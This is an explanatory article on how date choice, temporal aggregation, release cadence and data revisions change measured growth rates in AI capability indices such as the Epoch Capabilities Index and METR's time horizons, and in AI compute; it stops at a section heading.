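# How reporting frequency and aggregation over time change measured trends in AI capability and compute

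## What is measured, and how a growth rate is calculated from it

Statements about the pace of artificial intelligence usually rest on a growth rate. To calculate one, an analyst reduces several years of records of AI capability, or of the computing power behind it, to one figure per year. Epoch AI's data for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, shows progress slowing in 2025 if the analyst uses the best score at the end of each year, but speeding up if the analyst averages the best score over each year.

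### Four kinds of series

The most familiar kind of record is a dated score for a released model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish these scores in their launch documents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, also run tests and publish the results as they finish them, rather than on a fixed schedule. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has fifteen entries that add new models between March 2025 and May 2026, two of them on consecutive days and another two 72 days apart. METR also warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. As of May 2026, it had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

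Most releases are not the best model of their day, and many are smaller, cheaper versions of something stronger. A frontier series therefore keeps only the best score achieved up to each date, which makes it a running maximum:

F(t) = the highest score among all models released on or before day t

A model that raises F is a record model. In the dataset that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, 18 models set a record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 16 (arithmetic). Within one dataset, a frontier series can never fall. It also has a value for every day, although on nearly all of those days nobody measured anything new.

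Data on computing power come as flows or as stocks. A flow is a quantity measured over a period, such as the chips shipped in a quarter or a company's capital spending in a year. A stock is a quantity measured at a moment, such as the chips installed on 31 December. Listed companies report revenue and capital spending every quarter, but they seldom say how many AI chips of each type they sold or bought. Epoch AI estimates shipments from the evidence available and adds up past shipments to approximate the stock. One identity connects the two:

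stock at the end of a period = stock at the start + chips added − chips retired

The stock of computing capacity and the flow of new capacity can grow at quite different speeds. An article in the Russian trade press, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports an Epoch AI estimate for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out tasks of many steps. The stock, which is the capacity for this work of all AI chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The flow, which is the capacity added by chips sold in a single quarter, grew 3.3-fold over the same period. A headline about "growth in AI computing power" could use either figure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

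### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is informative only for a short time. Very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones all score near 100%, so the test separates models only in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, which would both probably do almost perfectly on an older test called WinoGrande. Their remedy is to join many benchmarks in one statistical model. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

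score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To move from an expected 20% to an expected 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. The fitting program estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using models that have taken several of the same tests to link the benchmarks. It does not use release dates, so any steady rise over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption in the calculation.

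The published index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. An AI model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues fitted their version by least squares. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026) says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The Bayesian fit produces a range of plausible values for each AI model, and Epoch AI publishes the mean and a 90% interval. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Because every fit uses all the data, an AI model's score can shift slightly when results for other models are added. An ECI value is therefore specific to a data edition, the state of the dataset on a given day.

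The formula also explains why analysts report ECI growth in points a year rather than as a percentage. It uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no expected score. Doubling them all while halving the slopes doesn't change any either. The scale is therefore a matter of choice, and Epoch AI sets it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage changes in an ECI score aren't meaningful because they depend on that choice. The step from 130 to 150 is a rise of 15%, but if Epoch AI had placed the same two models at 30 and 50, the step would still be 20 points and the rise would be 67%.

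The size of a point is also arbitrary, so a slope is meaningful only when compared with another slope. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI explains that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this is true only to the extent that the S-shaped formula is accurate.

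### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has a natural unit, which is human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take a skilled person anything from a second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of them and relied on researchers' estimates for the remainder. They then let each AI model attempt every task about eight times and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

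probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A stricter version uses 80% and gives horizons four to six times shorter.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI system takes to do them, which is typically several times less than a person takes on the tasks it completes. It is also not the longest task that a model has ever finished, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes it that way before setting out the correct procedure. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third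 and had mixed results on the rest.

The set of tasks limits what the method can measure. A later version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR expects 31 of them to take a person eight hours or more, and it regards measurements above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

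Time has a true zero, so ratios make sense, and two hours is twice one hour in any unit. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. That is a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings. On a linear axis, all the early models would lie flat along the bottom. A logarithmic axis represents equal multiples as equal distances, so a quantity that doubles at a constant pace appears as a straight line. METR chose this form partly because an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The uncertainty is also roughly proportional. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 320 minutes with an interval from 170 to 729, which is about half to more than twice the estimate.

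When ECI rises in a straight line over time, the logarithm of the time horizon does nearly the same. Ho and colleagues found that, across models with both measures, capability on their original scale predicted the logarithm of the horizon well (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). When the index launched, 5 points on the published scale corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. By this rule of thumb, 14 points a year implies 2.8 doublings a year, or one about every four months. The correspondence may not hold indefinitely, and it is not independent proof that either measure captures ability at work, since both depend heavily on tasks with clear, checkable answers.

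### Training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that chips carry out in order to produce a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, operations per second, and describes a chip or a data centre. An estimate of training compute often multiplies four quantities:

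training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak actually achieved × training time in seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each running at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The training run uses about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Developers of the largest models rarely publish this total, so outside researchers have to estimate the inputs, and an error in any one of them carries through to the total in the same proportion. Each estimate belongs to a particular model, as a benchmark score does, and an analyst can build a frontier series from the largest training run up to each date. FLOP counts have a true zero and span many powers of ten, so they too belong on a logarithmic scale.

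### From a series to a growth rate

For time horizons, training compute and chip capacity, the usual working assumption is that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Taking logarithms turns repeated multiplication into repeated addition, and the analyst can then fit a straight line. This is the log-linear fit:

ln y = a + b·t + e

In this equation y is an observed value, t is its date in days, and e is the vertical distance between the observation and the line. Ordinary least squares chooses a and b so that the sum of the squared distances is as small as possible. The slope is

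b = Σ(t − mean t)(ln y − mean ln y) / Σ(t − mean t)²

where the sums run over all observations. The formula gives most influence to the observations at the two ends of the record, because their dates lie furthest from the mean date. From b follow the two figures that readers normally see:

doubling time in days: T = ln 2 / b

annual factor: g = e^(365b) = 2^(365/T)

METR reports that the 50% horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019. Dividing 365 by 196.5 gives 1.86 doublings a year, so on this trend the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power 1.86, or about 3.6, each year. This is an annual increase of about 260%. The same conversion links the two figures that Bogaart and colleagues give for new computing capacity, a doubling every nine months and growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

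The same conversion applies to each end of an uncertainty interval. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. This is an annual growth factor of 3.4, with an interval of 2.9 to 4.6 (arithmetic). The ends swap because a shorter doubling time means faster growth, and the interval is no longer roughly symmetrical. The doubling time over a whole period also generally differs from the average of the doubling times within it. A quantity that doubles every four months for a year and then every twelve months for the next year doubles four times in 24 months. Its doubling time over the two years is therefore six months, while the average of four and twelve is eight.

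For the ECI, the analyst fits a line to the scores themselves rather than their logarithms, so b multiplied by 365 gives the growth in points per year. Epoch AI got its figure of 14 points per year by fitting a line to 13 record models. A line through only the earliest and latest of them, o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, would give 14.9 (arithmetic). The two figures are close because the other eleven models lie near the line.

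### Temporal aggregation and the four decisions

The analyst, or the organisation that supplies the data, often condenses the record before anyone fits a line to it. Temporal aggregation replaces observations made at fine intervals or irregular dates with one value per longer period. That value can be the total, the average, the maximum or the last value in the period, and taking the last value is also called point sampling. A total suits a flow such as shipments, since the shipments of four quarters add up to the shipments of a year. It does not suit a stock such as installed chips, because most of the chips in place at the end of March are still there at the end of June and would be counted twice. For stocks and scores, the choice is among the average, the maximum and the last value, and it can make a large difference to the calculated growth rate.

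For example, the dataset behind Epoch AI's trend contains eleven models released in the last quarter of 2025. Their average score is 149.3, and the maximum is 155.1, for GPT-5.2 Pro. The last value is 143.9, because the quarter's final release was GLM-4.7, a weaker model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The highest and lowest of these summaries differ by 11 points, or more than nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. If the analyst first builds the frontier series, which tracks the highest score to date, the quarter's maximum and last value are the same, because a running maximum never falls.

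Calculating a growth rate from such records requires choosing a date for each observation, a series, an interval and a window. For the date, Kwa and colleagues used the day the developer first announced the model, although METR's own measurement may follow weeks later. The series may include all releases or only record models, and it may measure a flow or a stock. The interval may be a month, a quarter or a year, or each observation may keep its own date. The window is the span of dates included in the fit, and it can matter more than the other three choices. METR reports a doubling time of 196.5 days for the full record and, on the same page, 88.6 days for models released since 2024.

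## Dating each observation

An analyst needs a date for each score to plot it on a trend line, and a single model has at least five possible dates: the end of its training, the start of its use inside the company that built it, its public release, its evaluation, and the publication of the result. The choice seldom makes much difference to a trend over several years, but it can determine the conclusion about a single quarter or a recent change of pace.

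### Five dates for one model

The date when a model finishes training is the natural one for studying how quickly a developer's methods improve, since the model's underlying abilities change little afterwards. Outsiders seldom learn this date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026 respectively. Even these dates are precise only to a month or two.

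A developer's staff may start using a model well before customers can. From then on, the model can speed up the developer's own research and do damage inside the company's systems, so a study of either effect needs the date of first internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the most capable models they had in house between 16 February and 16 March 2026. A dataset that accepts only public release dates can't include an internal model until it is released, and some models are never released.

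The public release date is the right one to use when asking what customers, competitors or attackers could use at a given time. It can be hard to determine, because a developer may announce a model on one day, open it to testers on another and sell access weeks later. The date in a model's name may also differ from its listed release date. In the table that Epoch AI used in September 2026, "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" has a release date of 25 January 2024.

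The evaluation date shows which task set and testing software the evaluators had at the time, while the publication date shows when outsiders could first have known the score. A forecaster testing a method on past data needs the publication date, because a fair test must exclude every score that was still unpublished when the forecast would have been made.

A delay between the date an analyst wants and the date in the dataset does no harm to a growth rate if it is the same for every model. All the points move to the right by the same distance, and the slope of the line stays as it was. A delay that changes over the record does alter the slope. For two models with scores C₁ and C₂, true dates t₁ and t₂, and delays L₁ and L₂,

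measured rate = (C₂ − C₁) / ((t₂ − t₁) + (L₂ − L₁))

Suppose a second model appears 365 days after the first and scores 14 points higher. If the recording delay is 30 days for the first model and 90 for the second, the recorded gap is 425 days and the measured rate is 12.0 points a year instead of 14. If the delays are reversed, the measured rate is 16.8 points a year.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of a quarter

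Epoch AI has published two different dates for the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier table, whose newest models are from December 2025, gives 9 April 2025. The September 2026 table gives 31 March, which falls in the previous quarter.

At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 142.67 points, using the September 2026 values. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.63, and no other model released in the first three months of 2025 beat o1. If Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated to March, the frontier gained 1.96 points in the first quarter and 2.88 in the second. The half-year gain is 4.84 points either way, but dating the model to April puts all of it in the second quarter.

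Google announced an experimental version of the model on 25 March 2025, but neither table gives that date. Kwa and colleagues date a model by its first announcement, which would put the 1.96 points in the first quarter. The April date may refer to the later preview version, since the earlier table lists the model as a "Preview".

The same nine-day difference hardly affects a fitted trend. An ordinary least-squares line through the 13 record models since September 2024 rises by 14.17 points a year with the March date and 14.21 with the April date (arithmetic). The fit uses the distance between dates, and nine days is a small part of the 635 days covered. A quarterly total, by contrast, depends only on which quarter each date falls in.

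Analysts can find these cases in advance by listing the record-setting models released near the end of a period. OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December 2024, is another example. If OpenAI had released it 15 days later, 6.0 points of progress would have moved from 2024 to 2025.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Dates also matter when assessing the strongest recent claim that AI progress has sped up, which comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and records of spending on AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the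 equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considers evidence from outside the index, and judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

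Anthropic had already published a lower estimate of the acceleration, 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model and its tests. According to Infobae, METR explains the difference by saying that it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. These models come at the end of the record, where they influence the slope most, and they evidently scored above the line through the older ones. METR would have had to leave them out if it had accepted only models with a public release date.

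Other choices change the figure more. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analytical methods and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

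METR says its estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, or because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI. It says the estimate could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points.

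Outsiders can't settle these questions from the published text. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

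### Whether mixed dates could create the speed-up

An unreleased model has no release date, so an analyst may date it by the end of its training instead. If the analyst dates public models by release, the unreleased ones appear too early on the chart relative to them. The unreleased models are also likely to be the newest and strongest in the dataset, so the trend line bends upwards at its end even if progress was steady.

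Suppose a developer's models improve by exactly one point a month, counted by release date, starting from a score of 0 at month 0. Six public models come out at two-month intervals, from month 0 to month 10. Three more finish training in months 9, 11 and 12 and come out three months later, so they score 12, 14 and 15. If an analyst plots the six public models by release date and the other three by the end of training, a line through all nine points has a slope of 1.24 points a month. Progress appears 24% faster than it was, although the rate never changed.

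Each month of delay between training and release adds about 0.08 to the slope in this example, so a ratio of 1.9 would require a delay of about eleven months. Model 4 would then reach the public in August or September 2027, a long delay for a company that released seven models between February and July 2026, according to Epoch AI's table. Correcting for a three-month delay would lower METR's 1.9 to about 1.5, the bottom of its interval. Mixed dates could therefore inflate the estimate but are unlikely to explain all of it.

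Two further pieces of evidence support this. First, the acceleration was already 1.7 in the system card, so the newer models that METR added account for only 0.2 of the estimate. Mixed dates could still explain the rest if Anthropic used them in its own calculation. Second, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models. dprkay (2026), who redrew the chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, takes each pair to be different versions of one underlying model. Two exact matches would be unlikely if METR had used the release date for one model in each pair and the end of training for the other, so it probably used the same kind of date for both.

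The delay matters more for a different objection. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier Opus line. The blog thezvi grants that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. On this view, fitting a line that rises faster after October 2025 misrepresents a single jump as a lasting change. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule this out because their scores keep climbing quickly after the jump. dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit, but finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace fits quite well.

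This last figure depends on a much shorter period. If about six months separate the first Mythos model from Model 4, a delay of roughly four months would make the old pace look 1.63 times as fast (arithmetic). The matching dates are evidence against such a mix-up for two of the models, but Model 4, the last point, has the most influence. If Anthropic releases these models, analysts could repeat the comparison using release dates alone.

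### Reporting lag

The most recent part of any series is incomplete because some results have not been published yet. On 20 March 2026, METR still described Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours, as the top model on its measure. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month but did not add the result to its public chart until 8 May. An analyst who downloaded the chart in late April would have seen no progress since the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February and might have concluded that the trend was flattening.

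Longer reviews take longer to appear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and covers an August report on the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, although it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, the company made as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in more than seven months.

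Fifteen days later, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next capabilities update, which covers only public models. It does not bring the earlier publication up to date, because the two describe different sets of models.

The simplest precaution is to end the fit some weeks before the download date, early enough that most results for the period it covers have normally arrived. An analyst who wants to use the latest weeks can treat the frontier in those weeks as a lower bound, since a late result can only raise it.

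### Revisions that change the slope

Publishers also correct results that are already public. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in the program that fits the success curves behind its time horizons. Until 3 March, the program used regularisation, a penalty that grew with the steepness of the curve, which made every curve slightly too flat.

The effect depended on the strength of the model. A strong model succeeds at most tasks, so its chance of success drops to 50% only among the longest tasks, where there are few data points to fit the curve to. A flatter curve lengthens the horizon of a strong model and shortens that of a weak model, which fails at most tasks. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

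If METR had cut every horizon by 20%, the doubling time would have stayed the same, because the ratios between models would not have changed. Cutting only the most recent horizons by 20% removes up to log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 doublings from the measured growth. For example, a horizon that grows from 10 to 640 minutes in two years doubles six times, or once every 122 days. Lowering only the final value to 512 minutes leaves 5.68 doublings, or one every 129 days. The effect is larger over a shorter window. With three doublings in one year, the same cut lengthens the doubling time from 122 to 136 days.

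METR found other reasonable changes with a similar effect. Capping the length of every task at eight hours lowers the horizons of recent models by 10–15% and those of older models by less, and some alternative curves lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Most of these results fall within METR's wide published intervals. But because the changes affect the newest models most, they tend to reduce the measured pace of growth as well as the latest value.

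A new set of tasks can also change an old result. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimate of that model's time horizon, 4 hours and 49 minutes. In January 2026, using the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, METR raised the estimate by 11% to 5 hours and 20 minutes. The March correction then lowered the values for recent models. An analyst who records each model's first published horizon and never updates it ends up with a series in which the method changes along with the models.

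*metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, compares METR's earlier estimate of about 3.3-fold growth a year with a new figure of about tenfold after the switch to Time Horizon 1.1. Some of this difference may come from the new tasks, but the tenfold figure also describes a more recent period. An analyst has to fit trends to both editions over the same dates to separate the two effects.

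### Comparing two editions of a dataset

Epoch AI's two tables show how to do this for the capabilities index. Both tables fix the scale with the same two models, so the scores are directly comparable. The next step is to match each model by its exact version and check the date and the score separately. Six of the models whose dates changed are:

| Model | Earlier table | September 2026 table |
|---|---|---|
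| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | 9 April 2025; 144.03 | 31 March 2025; 144.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025) | 17 June 2025; 146.18 | 5 June 2025; 145.84 |
| Grok-3 mini | 9 April 2025; 140.70 | 24 June 2025; 141.04 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 15 February 2024; 116.65 | 13 December 2023; 116.93 |
| Yi-34B | 22 November 2023; 117.47 | 2 November 2023; 117.04 |
| Yi 6B | 2 November 2023; 102.20 | 22 November 2023; 104.20 |

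The two Yi models, from the Chinese company 01.AI, have swapped dates. Only the first Gemini model in the list affects the frontier in the September table, and its date accounts for nearly all of the disagreement between the two editions about the first quarter of 2025. If the model is dated to March, the quarter's gain is 1.75 points on the earlier scores and 1.96 on the later ones, but if it is dated to April, the gain is zero on both.

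Score revisions can change a rate even when the dates agree. Both tables date o1-mini to 12 September 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025. The calculated rise in the index between these two models is 14.8 points a year with the earlier scores and 13.9 with the later ones. Analysts should make this comparison on models that appear in both editions before adding new models, so that they can separate the effect of revisions from the effect of additions.

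The largest discrepancy involves a model's label as well as its date. The earlier table has a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.32. The September table lists a May version with a score of 127.17 and a September version with 132.69. The earlier entry seems to combine the date of the older version with the score of the newer one. This made Gemini 1.5 Pro the record holder for the summer of 2024 and raised the frontier's gain in the second quarter to 5.75 points, compared with 3.49 in the later table (calculated from the tables). In the analysis that accompanies the earlier table, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, the first month of that quarter.

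## Turning model releases into a series

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the four models score between 154.3 and 161.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, all below the 162.5 of Claude Fable 5, released a month earlier. Plotting every release adds four points for that day, while plotting only record-setting models adds none. Plotting each company's own records adds only Muse Spark 1.1, because OpenAI already had a model that scored 161.7.

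### Which releases to include

A trend line fitted to all releases estimates how fast the average released model improves. Each model counts once, regardless of how many people use it. On 18 September 2024, Alibaba released six sizes of its Qwen2.5-Coder model, with scores from 87 to 119. Together, they have six times the weight in the trend line of o1-mini, which six days earlier had set the record at 136.6.

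The set of models in the dataset also changes over time. Epoch AI tries to include as many models as it can but concentrates on those that might be at the frontier, according to its *FAQ*. The lowest score in its table is 54 for 2023, from a small model, StableLM, and 142 for 2026. Some of the rise in the average probably comes from very weak models dropping out rather than from better models.

METR narrows its selection of models before testing them. When METR (2026) introduced its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. Record models made up 17 of the original 33 and 11 of the 14 re-estimated, so a line fitted to all the newer results is already close to a frontier line.

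Record models trace the state of the art, so they suit questions about the most anyone can do with AI at a given time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses only record models for its trend lines. Measurement error can determine which models count as records. GPT-5 Pro counts as one because it scored 0.29 points more than GPT-5, although the 90% interval for its score is 3.6 points wide. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) sees little point in caring whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above it.

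A new record can also come from a different kind of product than the previous record. Five of the 18 records between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 belong to OpenAI's Pro models, which have lower-scoring standard versions. The frontier rose by 14.1 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, but by 11.9 points a year from o1 to the standard GPT-5.5, released the same day as the Pro version (arithmetic). The table has no Pro version of o1, so the higher figure includes a move from a standard model to a Pro model. That figure is right for the best model available, but it overstates how fast OpenAI's standard product improved.

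To measure a company's pace, an analyst builds a separate running maximum from that company's models. Anthropic beat its own best score ten times between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but only the last of those ten models also led the field. When GPT-5 raised the overall record to 150.0 in August 2025, Anthropic's best score was 144.4. Ten months later, Claude Fable 5 raised both to 162.5. In that time the overall record grew at 14.9 points a year and Anthropic's best score at 21.5. Anthropic's rate was higher because 5.6 of the 18 points it gained closed the gap with OpenAI.

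The same method works for countries. Epoch AI compares the best Chinese and American models since 2023 and finds that the Chinese ones have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Measuring the gap in months avoids relying on the arbitrary size of an index point.

An average of the best N models on each date estimates the strength of the leading group. With N set to five, the average rose from 147.6 on 1 September 2025 to 161.1 a year later, a gain of 13.6 points. The record rose by 12.5, so the models just behind the leader had moved closer to it. One exceptional model affects the average much less than the record. But a company can occupy several places with similar models, and OpenAI had four of the five in September 2025. An analyst can prevent this by allowing each company only one model.

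The number five is arbitrary, and an alternative is to include every model within a fixed distance of the leader. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, do this for training compute. When they count models that exceed one-tenth of the largest training run to date, their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 models a year. They also forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

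### Epoch AI's four preparations

An analyst who is unsure which series to use can prepare several and compare the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) prepares the data for each of four capability measures in four ways.

The first, "SOTA (state of the art) on release", contains one point for each model that set a record, plotted at its release date. Epoch AI and METR had both used this as their default in earlier work.

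"Named releases" contains the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. It comes closest to matching how often the leading companies release flagship products. A model doesn't need a high score to qualify, so a lucky measurement cannot get it into the series. However, someone has to decide which variants are minor, and this is not always obvious, as with the three versions of GPT-5.6.

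"Daily max" assigns each day the highest score any model has reached by then. The resulting series stays flat for long stretches and then jumps suddenly, which is how users experience the frontier.

"Daily interpolated" also has a value for every day, but it joins consecutive records with straight lines. GPT-4 scored 126.19 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.51 in February 2024, so the series rises by about 0.001 points a day between them. This makes sense as a rough picture of progress inside the companies between launches. But nobody could have used a model with the interpolated score, and nobody could have calculated that score until the next record was set. A forecaster testing a method on past data therefore has to leave out interpolated values from after the last record known at the time.

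The choice changes the slope of a single straight line fitted from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The same 18 scores from the September 2026 table give a calculated slope of 13.6 points a year with one point per record model, 12.4 with the daily maximum and 12.7 with the interpolated series.

Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions held across all four preparations. The most important, based on comparing several curves, was that progress on three of the four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. This agreement makes it unlikely that the speed-up was a by-product of one way of preparing the data. But it is weaker support than four separate datasets would give, because three of the preparations use the same list of record models and the fourth, the named releases, probably includes many of them. If reasoning models' scores were too high, the error would affect all four.

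### How release cadence affects the measured pace

Epoch AI included the interpolated series because, when values are carried forward, more frequent releases alone can make progress look faster. New records have become much more frequent. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, according to a count by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

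To see the effect, suppose that the underlying capability of the best models grows steadily by r points a day and that a new record appears every D days. On the day of a record, the daily maximum is equal to the underlying value. It then stays flat while the underlying value keeps rising, and just before the next record it is r × D points too low. On average,

shortfall of the daily maximum = r × D / 2

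If underlying progress is 14 points a year, the daily maximum falls short of the underlying line by an average of 3.5 points when records come every 180 days and 0.9 points when they come every 45. Moving from 180-day to 45-day intervals therefore raises the daily maximum by an extra 2.6 points, even though underlying progress has not changed. Spread over two years, this adds 1.3 points a year, or about 9%, to the measured pace. Interpolation removes the effect because the records and the straight lines between them all lie on the underlying line.

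A fit with one point per record model has no such shortfall, but cadence affects it in another way. Ordinary least squares counts each point equally, so a period with many releases gets more weight than a quiet period of the same length. If r_k is the growth rate between record k and the next one, and Δ_k is the number of days between them, then the formula for the fitted slope can be rewritten as a weighted average of these rates:

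b = Σ w_k r_k

w_k = Δ_k × Σ_{i>k}(t_i − mean t) / Σ_i(t_i − mean t)²

The weights add up to 1. If growth were constant, every r_k would be the same and the weights would make no difference. When growth varies, a cluster of recent releases moves the mean date later and reduces the weight of the early period.

GPT-4 stayed at the top for 352 days, which is 30% of the time between its release and that of Claude Fable 5, and the frontier rose by only 0.32 points over those days. This slow period has a weight of about 15% in the fit to the 18 record models and 21% in the fit to the interpolated series. The lower weight helps explain why the line through the record models is steeper. Both weights are below 30% because least squares puts more weight on growth in the middle of a series than on growth near its ends.

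The right weighting depends on whether the pace of progress is constant and on the question being asked. If the true pace is constant and each score has its own random error, each release is separate evidence and should get equal weight. If the pace changes and the question is how fast AI improved over the whole period, a quiet month should count as much as a busy one. When Epoch AI compared its curves, it calculated prediction errors for the two release-based preparations both per release and on daily interpolated values, so that busy periods did not dominate.

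### The best of several noisy scores

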